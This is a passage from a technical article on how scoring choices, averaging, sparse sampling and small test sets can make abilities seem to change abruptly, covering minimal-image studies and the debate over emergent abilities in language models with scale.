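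The exponent for meaningful sentences also changed with the noise, falling from about 2.5 when listeners caught nearly every word towards 1.6 as the word score approached zero. In heavy noise, people tended to get the whole sentence or none of it. At −9 dB they recognised 37% of the words and 16% of the sentences. If they had recognised each of the four words independently, they would have got only 2% of the sentences. A fixed exponent of 4 would therefore have predicted a much steeper drop in sentence scores than occurred.

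For a network, too, dividing the logarithm of the string score by the logarithm of the digit score gives j at each noise level. If j stays constant, the sudden drop in the string score adds no information to the digit curve. But a low j alone doesn't show why errors cluster, because helpful context and differences in noise between photographs both lower it.

### Averages over images that fail at different levels

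Averaging can hide sudden drops. Suppose a network labels each of 1,000 images correctly when the noise is below that image's threshold and wrongly when it is above. Mean accuracy at noise level σ is then the share of images whose thresholds are above σ. If the thresholds are spread evenly between σ = 0.2 and σ = 1.0, mean accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% to 0% over that range, even though the network fails suddenly on each image.

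A thousand equally difficult images, each with a success rate that falls gradually from 1 to 0, could produce the same straight line. At σ = 0.6, mean accuracy is 50% in both cases, but testing two noisy copies of each image is enough to tell them apart. With abrupt thresholds, the network gets half the images right both times and the other half wrong both times. With gradual failure, it gets a quarter right both times, a quarter wrong both times, and the remaining half right once.

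The share of images that the network gets right on both of two noisy copies is the average of the squared success rates. Subtracting the square of the mean accuracy gives the variance in success rate between images. With many copies at many noise levels, researchers can plot each image's success rate against noise and measure the curve's midpoint and width. The spread of the midpoints then shows how much of the mean curve's width comes from differences between images.

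Each noisy copy of an image needs its own random noise pattern. If researchers reuse one pattern and only increase its strength, the network's label for that image switches at specific strengths, so every per-image curve is a step or a series of steps, even for the flat-boundary classifier. Averaging over training runs can also hide abrupt changes. The accuracy curves published by Tahmassebpur and colleagues are means of 100 runs at each noise level.

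### Too few noise levels

Under the flat-boundary formula, accuracy is 99.96% at σ = 0.3m and 54% at σ = 9m. An experimenter who raises the noise thirtyfold between readings could record only these two values. The plot would then show a sudden drop, although accuracy actually falls over a thirteenfold range of noise. Wide gaps between readings can also hide a real jump, so Seidler and Abel's 2024 readings couldn't rule one out.

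Two neighbouring readings on either side of a fall give only an upper limit on its width. Measuring the width requires several readings inside the fall, which take little extra compute for test-time noise because the network needs no retraining. Spacing the readings evenly in the logarithm of κ also helps, since equal numbers of diffusion steps can cover very unequal ranges of noise.

### Too few test items

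A test of n items can't reliably detect success rates far below 1/n. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−nr). If the serial-number reader is tested on 1,000 photographs at each noise level, a success rate far below 1 in 1,000 will usually show up as zero.

| Digit accuracy q | Expected complete strings in 1,000 | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
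| 0.8 | 12 | almost 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 96% |

As the accuracy per digit, q, falls from 0.6 to 0.1, which is the level of guessing, the network loses most of its ability to read digits, but the string score will almost certainly be zero throughout. If n attempts produce no successes, we can rule out only success rates above about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Schaeffer and colleagues list this limited ability to measure low success rates among the reasons language models' abilities can seem to appear suddenly.

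In the speech experiment, eight listeners at −9 dB recognised 17% of the words in random-word sentences but identified no complete sentence in 320 attempts between them. If they recognised each word independently at that rate, fewer than one complete sentence would be expected in 320 attempts, so zero was the most likely score and doesn't indicate a sudden loss of ability. Low counts also affected the fitted exponent. Boothroyd and Nittrouer excluded scores below 5% or above 95%, where small errors have large effects on the logarithms. This left only 16 of the 40 listeners for the random-word sentences.

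Classifiers have a similar problem near chance level. In the two-class flat-boundary case, the excess over 50% is about 0.4m/σ in strong noise, and the standard error of measured accuracy is 0.5/√n. The excess sinks below two standard errors at

σ ≈ 0.4m√n.

The same network seems to reach chance level at σ = 4m when tested on 100 images and at σ = 40m when tested on 10,000. A small test also makes the plateau at low noise look flatter than it is. If the error rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 images will usually show no errors at either level.

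### Curves rescaled to the same height

Researchers often rescale accuracy so that every network's curve runs from 1 to 0. This helps compare widths but removes the differences in best accuracy. For example, two networks on a ten-class test, where chance is 10%, would both have curves running from 1 to 0 even if their best accuracies differed.

| | Weak network | Strong network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without noise | 30% | 90% |
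| Accuracy with noise | 25% | 60% |
| Rescaled accuracy with noise | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The weak network looks more robust after rescaling, although the strong one is 35 points more accurate on the same noisy images. Rescaling also magnifies measurement error more for weak networks. An error of 2 points becomes 0.1 on the weak network's rescaled curve and 0.025 on the strong one's, so random scatter in the weak network's measurements can look like a change in the shape of its curve.

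Rescaling between the highest and lowest values in the data is worse. Claude Opus 5's decline of about 6 points in *Geometric Parrots* would then run from 1 to 0 and look like a complete collapse. Chance level and clean accuracy are safer endpoints, as long as the researchers also publish the original values.

### The smallest recognisable piece of a picture

A dispute about cropped images shows how much the choice of test items can matter. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest pieces of a picture that people can recognise. They started with ten greyscale images. Whenever at least half of the viewers recognised a piece, the researchers tested five reduced versions of it, either cropped further or at lower resolution. They called a piece minimal if people recognised it but none of its five reductions. About 14,000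 people took part, each seeing only one piece of each image, and they judged 3,553 pieces in total.

Recognition dropped by an average of 57 percentage points between a minimal piece and its least recognisable reduction. These numbers imply about 40 viewers per piece, so a recognition rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points, far too small to explain the drop. Computer vision models showed no comparable drop on the same pieces. In the main comparison, the gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the models. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked.

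Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) objected in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* that the pieces had been selected using human responses. Each minimal piece is, by definition, only just recognisable to people, but it may be far from a machine's recognition threshold. Averaging a model's results over these pieces is like averaging over images with different thresholds, and it hides any sharp drops the model has. Many models also failed on the minimal pieces themselves, so their scores could not fall much further.

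Funke and colleagues repeated the search with BagNet-33, a network that classifies pictures from patches 33 pixels wide, and used the network's own probabilities to select the pieces. They defined the gap more strictly than Ullman's team, comparing each minimal piece with its best reduction instead of its worst. The average gap was still 0.99. For a picture of glasses, the probability the network gave to the right class fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single reduction.

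Other searches based on machine responses also found sudden drops. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, tested every square region of a given size in 500 ImageNet pictures. When the regions were a fifth as wide as the picture's shorter side, shrinking them by two pixels could flip ResNet's answer between right and wrong in almost 8% of cases. People can hardly see the difference between such crops. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020) also reports sharp changes in a network tested on the smallest patches it could recognise.

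The gaps of 0.99 and 0.71 are not directly comparable. The human figure is a share of people, so differences between viewers smooth the drop. The network's figure is a change in the probability that a single network assigns, and such networks often assign probabilities close to 0 or 1. The selection rule also inflates the human figure. According to Funke and colleagues, who cite a personal communication, the human data include only minimal pieces that more than 65% of people recognised and reductions that fewer than 20% did, so every pair has a gap of more than 45 points.

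The researchers could use nine pictures from the original study. BagNet-33 had minimal pieces for only three of them, because it didn't reliably recognise the other six even in full. In a larger set of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, about 60% had minimal pieces. The new search is strong evidence that sharp drops aren't unique to people. It doesn't show that people and networks rely on the same details, and the pieces they need are different.

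A later study of video has the same design problem, because it also used human recognition to select the crops. In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) cropped 36 kitchen clips until people could no longer name the action. At the last step, human recognition fell by 31 to 43 points, depending on the action, while a video model's results ranged from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 19.

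The model's starting confidence was another limitation. To match the 59% of people who recognised the minimal crops of "put" actions, Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues used the model's most confident 59% of crops. In their example, the cut-off was a confidence of about 0.15, so a crop that started there could lose no more than about 15 percentage points. The model may well degrade more gradually than people do, but a fair test would also need crops that the model itself can only just recognise.

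### When only complete success counts

An all-or-nothing score can still be the right choice. If a warehouse uses 20-digit numbers to route parcels, a number with even one wrong digit is useless, because it can send a parcel to the wrong place. The fall from 82% to 12% is then a real fall in useful output, and a digit accuracy of 90% would overstate how well the system works. If errors are independent, the warehouse needs a digit accuracy above 99.7% to read 95% of its numbers correctly. Its engineers should still track digit errors to predict the collapse from tests at lower noise, as long as they also check how the errors cluster.

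## The claim that abilities appear abruptly with scale, and the objection that scoring creates the jump

Scoring is also central to the dispute about language models. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text. Its scale is its number of adjustable parameters, or the amount of computation used to train it. On some tests, small models score at chance level and large ones far above it. Researchers disagree about whether the models' abilities change suddenly or only their scores do. Both sides set out their main arguments in 2022 and 2023, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

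### The 2022 claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a plot of score against scale, the score stays near chance and then rises well above it. They call this a phase transition, by which they mean a change in behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. This is a looser idea than a critical transition.

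Three of their examples appear below. The percentages for addition and for the largest Gopher model come from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022).

| Test and model family | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 (OpenAI) | under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
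| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Gopher (DeepMind) | about 25%, which is chance level, at 7 billion | 60% at 280 billion |
| Word in Context, on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | chance level for GPT-3 at 175 billion | above chance for PaLM (Google) at 540 billion |

The gaps in size between models are wide. The Gopher family has no model between 7 and 280 billion parameters, a 39-fold range, so its MMLU score could have jumped at one size or climbed steadily across that range. GPT-3's accuracy on addition problems rises from 8% to 80% across a 13-fold gap in size.

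Wei and colleagues found most of their examples in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks compiled by about 450 researchers. Two members of the team sorted 210 tasks by hand and judged 67 to be emergent and 58 to improve smoothly. Most of the rest stayed at chance level or followed no clear trend. The team acknowledges that "near-random" is a subjective standard. They also say an ability has no fixed threshold, since on 14 tasks PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and Google's LaMDA (137 billion) did not.

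As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, the claim has two parts, sharpness and unpredictability. A rise is sharp if it happens over a narrow range of scale, and unpredictable if no one can tell from the scores of smaller models where it will begin. A curve can have one property without the other. Someone who knows the law behind a steep curve can predict it, and a slow rise can start at an unexpected scale.

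### Breakthroughness and linearity

The BIG-bench team proposed two measures to separate sudden from steady improvement. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, who trace some jumps to differences between training runs, use the same measures. Let y₁, y₂, … be the scores of a family of models in order of size, and let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the lowest score belongs to the larger model. Then

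linearity = I / √(mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²),

breakthroughness = I / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²).

If five models score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, linearity and breakthroughness both equal 4. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80, linearity falls to 2.1, while breakthroughness rises to 80 because the size of the one large step does not affect the median.

Breakthroughness is very sensitive to the flat part of the curve. With scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 80, breakthroughness is 800, although the jump is almost the same. If all four smaller models score exactly zero, as can happen on a small test, the formula divides by zero. Both measures also use only the order of the models, so a 39-fold gap in size counts as one step, the same as a doubling.

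### Progress that the scores missed

Wei and colleagues themselves found that models can improve while their scores stay flat. In an appendix, they measured cross-entropy loss, a continuous measure that falls as a model assigns a higher probability to the right answer, on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's scores rose suddenly. On the three tasks that required a written answer, models with up to about 27 billion parameters got nearly everything wrong, yet their loss fell with model size. Loss also fell on the three multiple-choice tasks while accuracy remained near chance.

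On the multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together until the scale where accuracy rose, then separated. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports a similar separation in models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, on six tasks chosen because performance on them improves abruptly with scale.

Wei and colleagues concluded that small models make progress that exact match and accuracy don't show. But they still called the abilities emergent, because there was no straightforward way to predict from the loss where the scores would rise.

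### The 2023 objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this observation into a general argument:

- The probability that a model gets each token right rises smoothly with scale.
- Many scores are not proportional to that probability. Exact match follows the q^L rule when errors are independent. Multiple-choice accuracy switches from 0 to 1 when the right option overtakes the others.
- Small test sets record low success rates as zero, which hides the progress of smaller models.
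- The apparent jump therefore belongs to the score, and should disappear under a different score or a larger test.

In their illustrative model, the loss per token is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The probability of a correct token is e^(−loss). The next table uses invented constants, with a loss of 1 at one billion parameters and α = −0.5.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Each token right | All five tokens right | Average wrong tokens out of five |
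|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 3.16 | 4% | 0.00001% | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

A model with 0.1 billion parameters would almost certainly get none of 100 five-token answers right, and a model with 1 billion would get none right about half the time. The ability would then seem to appear somewhere before 10 billion, although the loss follows a single power law throughout. So a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the model. The researchers tested in three ways whether this explains the published jumps.

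### What happens when the score changes

The first test used arithmetic, for which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gave credit only for exact answers. Schaeffer and colleagues queried four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with size. Performance improved smoothly when they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer.

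The data cover only four model sizes, with a 26-fold gap between the largest two, so they can't show either curve in detail. A model can also reduce its edit distance by learning that the answer should have five digits, without getting better at addition. The result still shows that improvement in the same outputs can look abrupt under one score and gradual under another.

For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-bench results, because most other models were not open to outside testing. They searched for jumps using breakthroughness, and found possible ones under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scores. In examples that Wei had labelled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities. They also took multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's accuracy had jumped and rescored its answers with the Brier score,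 which made the jumps disappear.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all tasks use one of these two scores. If most do, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Wei's definition also refers to chance level, which favours scores that have one. The LaMDA comparison is stronger evidence because it changes the score while keeping the models and tasks the same.

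Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that researchers who search through so many results will find some jumps by chance. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about 10 model families, and estimate about a million combinations, though those figures multiply to about 88,000. The warning still holds with the smaller number, but chance is a poor explanation for jumps on the same arithmetic test in both GPT-3 and LaMDA.

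In the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image networks, where they knew of no reports of abrupt abilities. They trained autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, on CIFAR-100. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the score was the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, it stayed near zero and then rose suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed similar jumps when they got credit only for labelling several images in a row correctly. The experiments show that scoring alone can produce a jump. They do not measure how often it did so in language models, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

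In a 2023 reply, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei objects to the choice of score. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and would show little about whether the model can add, though 37 may be closer than −2.591. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) gives the opposing intuition that, for 100 + 278, an answer of 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34.

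Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares sudden gains in ability to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Long chains of reasoning are similar because one wrong step can ruin the answer. This is a reason to treat a sudden rise in scores as important in practice, even though the scoring rule can cause it. Wei's reply is therefore stronger as an argument about what users should care about than as evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

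### Measuring very low success rates

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the claim about small test sets by generating more arithmetic problems. Every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance, even on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the q^L rule predicts.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) improved the measurement without adding questions. Its method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly, with random variation, until it has passed r times. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues usually set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts, so they could detect success rates near 1 in 100,000.

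The estimate tends to be too high when successes are rare. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the estimate averages about 7 in 1,000 when sampling stops at the first success, and about 2 in 1,000 when it stops at the second. So the method is better at showing that a small model sometimes succeeds than at measuring how often.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and looked for the law

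success rate = exp(−cN^(−α)),

where c and α are positive constants fitted for each task. It has the same form as the model of Schaeffer and colleagues. If it holds, log(−log(success rate)) falls in a straight line against log N. They fitted the law to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of the largest one. They used either one curve for the whole test or a separate curve for each question, with help from the loss on hard questions.

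| Test | Actual success rate | Prediction from one curve | Prediction from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Writing code, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The headline error, 0.05%, is in the first row. The other errors with separate curves are about 3%, 2% and 19%. The predictions reach only from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters, or about 2.6 times the training compute. But Wei and colleagues classed one of the tasks, Emoji Movie, as emergent. It asks for the film that a row of emojis represents. The small models would have scored zero on an ordinary test, but PassUntil measured steady progress that was useful for prediction.

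Other tasks did not fit the law. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-bench tasks in which the model has to follow an unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, the line bent downwards, meaning the success rate improved faster and faster relative to the law, which they call "accelerated emergence". On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so the shape of the curve remained unclear.

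Requiring many correct steps can't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step's success rate follows the law, improvement in the whole chain's success rate slows down. The steps that improve quickly drive the early gains, and the slowest step then limits further gains.

Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits, or groups of internal connections, each able to do the task. Small models would depend on a circuit that improves slowly with size, and larger models on one that improves faster. A formula with two circuits fitted the data better, but it has four adjustable constants instead of two, so a better fit is expected. They call their check of this idea superficial and stress that they fitted the accelerating curves after the fact rather than predicting them.

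Acceleration in this sense differs from emergence in the 2022 sense. Wei and colleagues had classed this group of tasks as improving smoothly. PassUntil also works only where guessing almost never succeeds, so it can't settle the question for the many multiple-choice examples, such as MMLU.

### Continuous scores that also jump

The assumption that the underlying probabilities improve smoothly on every task is harder to defend. Its main support comes from scaling laws, which describe average loss over a broad range of text. Ganguli and colleagues point out that any one skill is a tiny part of that average, so it can change abruptly while the average hardly moves. They compare this to daily weather, which varies much more than seasonal averages.

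Wei's best example is a task that involves converting words from the International Phonetic Alphabet. Cross-entropy loss on this task has a large kink at the scale where LaMDA's score rises, so switching to log-probability doesn't remove the whole effect.

The LaMDA models differ in the amount of training data as well as in size. Wei and colleagues report that the models from 1.1 to 29 billion parameters each trained on 132 to 142 billion tokens, while the model with 69 billion parameters trained on 292 billion and the one with 137 billion trained on 674 billion. This increase in training data coincides with the rise in scores and may contribute to the kink, but it doesn't explain why the kink is larger for phonetic conversion than for arithmetic.

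Partial-credit scores provide weaker evidence. On three tasks with written answers, Wei and colleagues found that scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with a reference answer, jumped at the same scale as exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that these scores are also sharp. BLEU, for example, multiplies the shares of matching runs of one, two, three and four words. In their example, a perfect three-word answer scores zero because it has no run of four words. In their simulations, one version of ROUGE also changes steeply when the error rate per token changes slightly. They did not analyse BLEURT, another partial-credit score that Wei and colleagues used.

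Wei also cites tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes before they rise. Exact-match scores could not fall if every token became steadily easier to predict, so exact-match scoring doesn't easily explain the dips. But multiple-choice accuracy could fall even as the right answer became more probable, if the probability of a wrong option grew faster. The dips therefore don't prove that the probability of the right answer changed direction.

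### Whether a smooth score predicts the jump

Even if a continuous score improves steadily, researchers need to know at what scale the score they care about will rise. Wei argues that a smooth proxy that could predict this from small models would be very valuable, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of one. Plotting log-probability for models whose results are already known is easier than making such a prediction. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the objection provides no way to predict which scores will jump, or when.

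Wei gives a similar answer to the objection that curves look abrupt because too few model sizes were tested. Even if more sizes would reveal a smooth rise, he argues, extrapolating from the flat part would not predict it. He also replies to critics who blame the logarithmic scale axis, pointing out that GPT-3's arithmetic score still rises suddenly between 7 and 13 billion parameters on a linear axis.

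Later in 2023, Hu and colleagues partly met the demand for predictions, at least for written answers and a small increase in scale. Performance on multiple-choice tests proved harder to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined five model families and twelve benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. When they instead measured the right answer's share of the probability given to the available options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high.

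The share depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which also change with scale and are harder to predict. The Brier score did not restore the lost correlation, although it had removed LaMDA's jumps in 2023. A curve can therefore look smooth under a continuous score and still be unpredictable.

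## Sharp changes with scale that remain under continuous scores

Switching to a continuous score does not remove every jump. On some tests, language models start to improve only after their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text, falls below a certain value. On other tests, training runs of the same size either succeed or fail, with few results in between. Neither pattern is enough to establish a critical transition, which would also have to sharpen around a fixed point as the system grows.

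### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested each model about every 43 billion tokens. On twelve benchmarks, all three sizes followed roughly the same curve, so a small model performed about as well as a larger one once it had trained enough to reach the same loss. This helps explain why abilities don't appear at a fixed model size. For example, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat GPT-3, with 175 billion, on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text.

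Performance on eight of the benchmarks improved steadily from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of maths word problems).

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores. The probability of the right option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this wasn't progress on the task. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although neither can tell right answers from wrong ones. The tested models' Brier scores fell below 0.75 only after the loss had passed the threshold.

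However, a model can have a Brier score above 0.75 and still be more accurate than chance. For example, a model that picks the right option 40% of the time, always with complete confidence, scores 1.2. The argument works here because accuracy and the probability of the right option were also flat.

Du and colleagues use the same reasoning against the 2023 result in which LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that the published scores were averaged over the answer options, because one score would otherwise be implausibly low. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks, and only the largest model did better than guessing. The smaller models' smooth improvement could then come from becoming less confident in wrong answers.

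In Du and colleagues' formula, performance stays at chance while the loss is above the threshold of 2.2, then improves steadily as the loss falls below it. If the curve has a kink there, it could be a critical transition without a jump, but a smooth start would look much the same. Accuracy near 25% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points on MMLU's 14,042 questions and 1.2 points on C-Eval's 1,346, so small early gains would not be detectable.

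The curves for the three model sizes overlapped without horizontal rescaling, which suggests a crossover, but the measurements are too coarse to rule out a slight sharpening with size. The loss threshold of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other model families, because loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens.

### Whether the answer format explains the threshold

A model might know many of the answers to MMLU but score poorly until it learns how multiple-choice questions work. Zhao and colleagues, citing earlier research, attribute MMLU's jumps to this. Results on two of the other benchmarks are evidence against this explanation for the loss threshold. GSM8K requires a worked solution rather than a multiple-choice answer, but performance began to rise at about the same loss. RACE, a reading test, uses multiple-choice exam questions with examples in the prompt, much as MMLU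 does, but performance improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that RACE and MMLU differ in difficulty, since RACE supplies a passage to read while MMLU requires knowledge from school, university and professional exams.

RACE is a better counterexample than GSM8K. Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by whether the final answer matched exactly. Under that score, accuracy on multi-step problems can stay near zero while each step becomes more reliable, so GSM8K's flat stretch may have a different cause from MMLU's. RACE shows that models could use a multiple-choice format at losses well above 2.2. They may have used it less reliably on harder questions, but the format alone is unlikely to explain the threshold.

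### Training runs that split into two groups

Most scaling curves use only one training run per model size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained 200 small transformers at each size, with different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They varied either the depth (1 to 12 layers) or the width (1 to 12 attention heads per layer, which process the input in parallel). The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards and using markers to line up the digits. The researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

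At many network sizes, the runs formed a low-accuracy cluster and a high-accuracy cluster. As the networks grew, the most common accuracy jumped from the low cluster to the high one. But the mean accuracy and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually, except for a larger step between two and three layers.

Suppose, for example, that failed runs score 0%, successful runs score 80%, and the chance of success rises steadily with model size.

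| Relative model size | Share of runs that succeed | Mean accuracy | Most common accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| 8 | 80% | 64% | 80% |

A researcher who trains one model at each of these sizes has a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 80%, at a size that depends on luck. In most other cases, accuracy would go up and down as size increased.

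Zhao and colleagues also scored each run with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in each answer, averaged over the test sums. The runs still formed two clusters, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create them. The researchers used the worst token because errors are rare, and an average over the whole answer would hide them. The result therefore shows a sharp difference between runs on the worst token of each answer, not on every digit.

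A second task, counting upwards from one number to another, used 250 seeds per model size. Some seeds gave an almost straight scaling curve, while others gave an abrupt jump. The most extreme examples come from a search through all the seeds, and runs at different model sizes aren't meaningfully related just because they share a seed.

In counting, mean accuracy also fell and then rose as the networks became wider, even though the mean among successful runs kept rising. Changes in the share of successful runs caused the dip. This suggests another explanation for the language-model tasks on which scores fall before they rise.

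### A minimum capacity

The two clusters appeared abruptly as the networks grew. On the addition task, highly successful runs appeared once the networks had three layers or two heads per layer, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity needed to learn the skill. Most runs succeed only at much larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size could greatly overestimate the size needed. On the counting task, single-layer networks failed on long sequences whatever their width, even though they were nearly perfect at the lengths used in training.

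A lower limit on depth is plausible because some procedures need several steps in sequence. It is harder to judge how abruptly success becomes possible. Layers and heads come in whole numbers, so there is no network to test between two layers and three. Even if 200 runs all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 1.5%. The paper is also inconsistent about where the limit lies, since an appendix lists two-layer networks among those with the clearest split on the addition task.

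Zhao and colleagues found a similar split when they trained networks from scratch to turn English-like statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The question examples in the training data fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a wrong one, which moves the first auxiliary verb. On test sentences where the rules disagreed, three-layer networks formed a single group at around 70% accuracy. Six-layer networks followed one rule more consistently. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

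Mean accuracy can also change sharply. When the researchers varied the training sentences instead of the network's size, it jumped from near 0% to about 80% once 10% of the sentences favoured the correct rule.

### A test with pretrained language models

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then continued training the whole model on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 runs for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20, apparently for the larger model.

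| Model size | MMLU share of training data | MMLU accuracy across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | mostly near 0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion parameters | above 20% | all around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | all around 25% or above |

For the smaller model at 10%, the split also appeared in the loss on the test questions. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from the best-fitting distribution with one peak, gave p < 0.001. This means that results from a single-peaked distribution would rarely look so divided. At 5%, clusters were visible in the loss but not in accuracy, which was close to zero for nearly all the runs. The models' overall training loss, by contrast, had a single smooth peak.

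Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the failed runs, with accuracy near 0%, did worse than chance. They didn't produce valid multiple-choice answers, so this split mainly reflects whether a run learned the answer format. Du and colleagues' models already scored 25% before they reached the loss threshold, so the two studies probably captured different steps in learning to answer MMLU questions. However, some scoring methods give 25% even to a model that doesn't understand the format.

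### Consequences for the two positions

Networks of the same size, with the same data and settings, can succeed or fail at addition depending on the seed. This contradicts the simplest form of the emergence claim, that an ability appears at a particular model size. Clusters also remain under continuous scores, which contradicts the simplest form of the scoring objection, that a continuous score will turn any jump into a smooth curve.

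The addition experiment is consistent with the more careful claims on both sides. Wei and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that abilities have no fixed threshold in size, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out real jumps. But the experiment shows that predicting a larger model's score requires knowing both the chance that a run succeeds and how well successful runs perform, and one run per size can't separate these.

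It is uncertain how far this applies to the largest models. Replacing the top of a pretrained network leaves most of its knowledge in the layers below, so the model in the Qwen runs mainly had to relearn how to turn that knowledge into answers. The training data also contained a much higher share of exam questions than ordinary pretraining data. A frontier model starts with random weights in every layer and trains on far more text, which could either reduce the differences between seeds or create new ones.

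Evidence from complete training runs suggests smaller differences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites a 2025 comparison by van der Wal and colleagues in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across seeds, although a few runs differed substantially. Two clusters are therefore a real possibility for large models, but the Qwen experiment can't show how common they are.

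### Sudden changes within a training run

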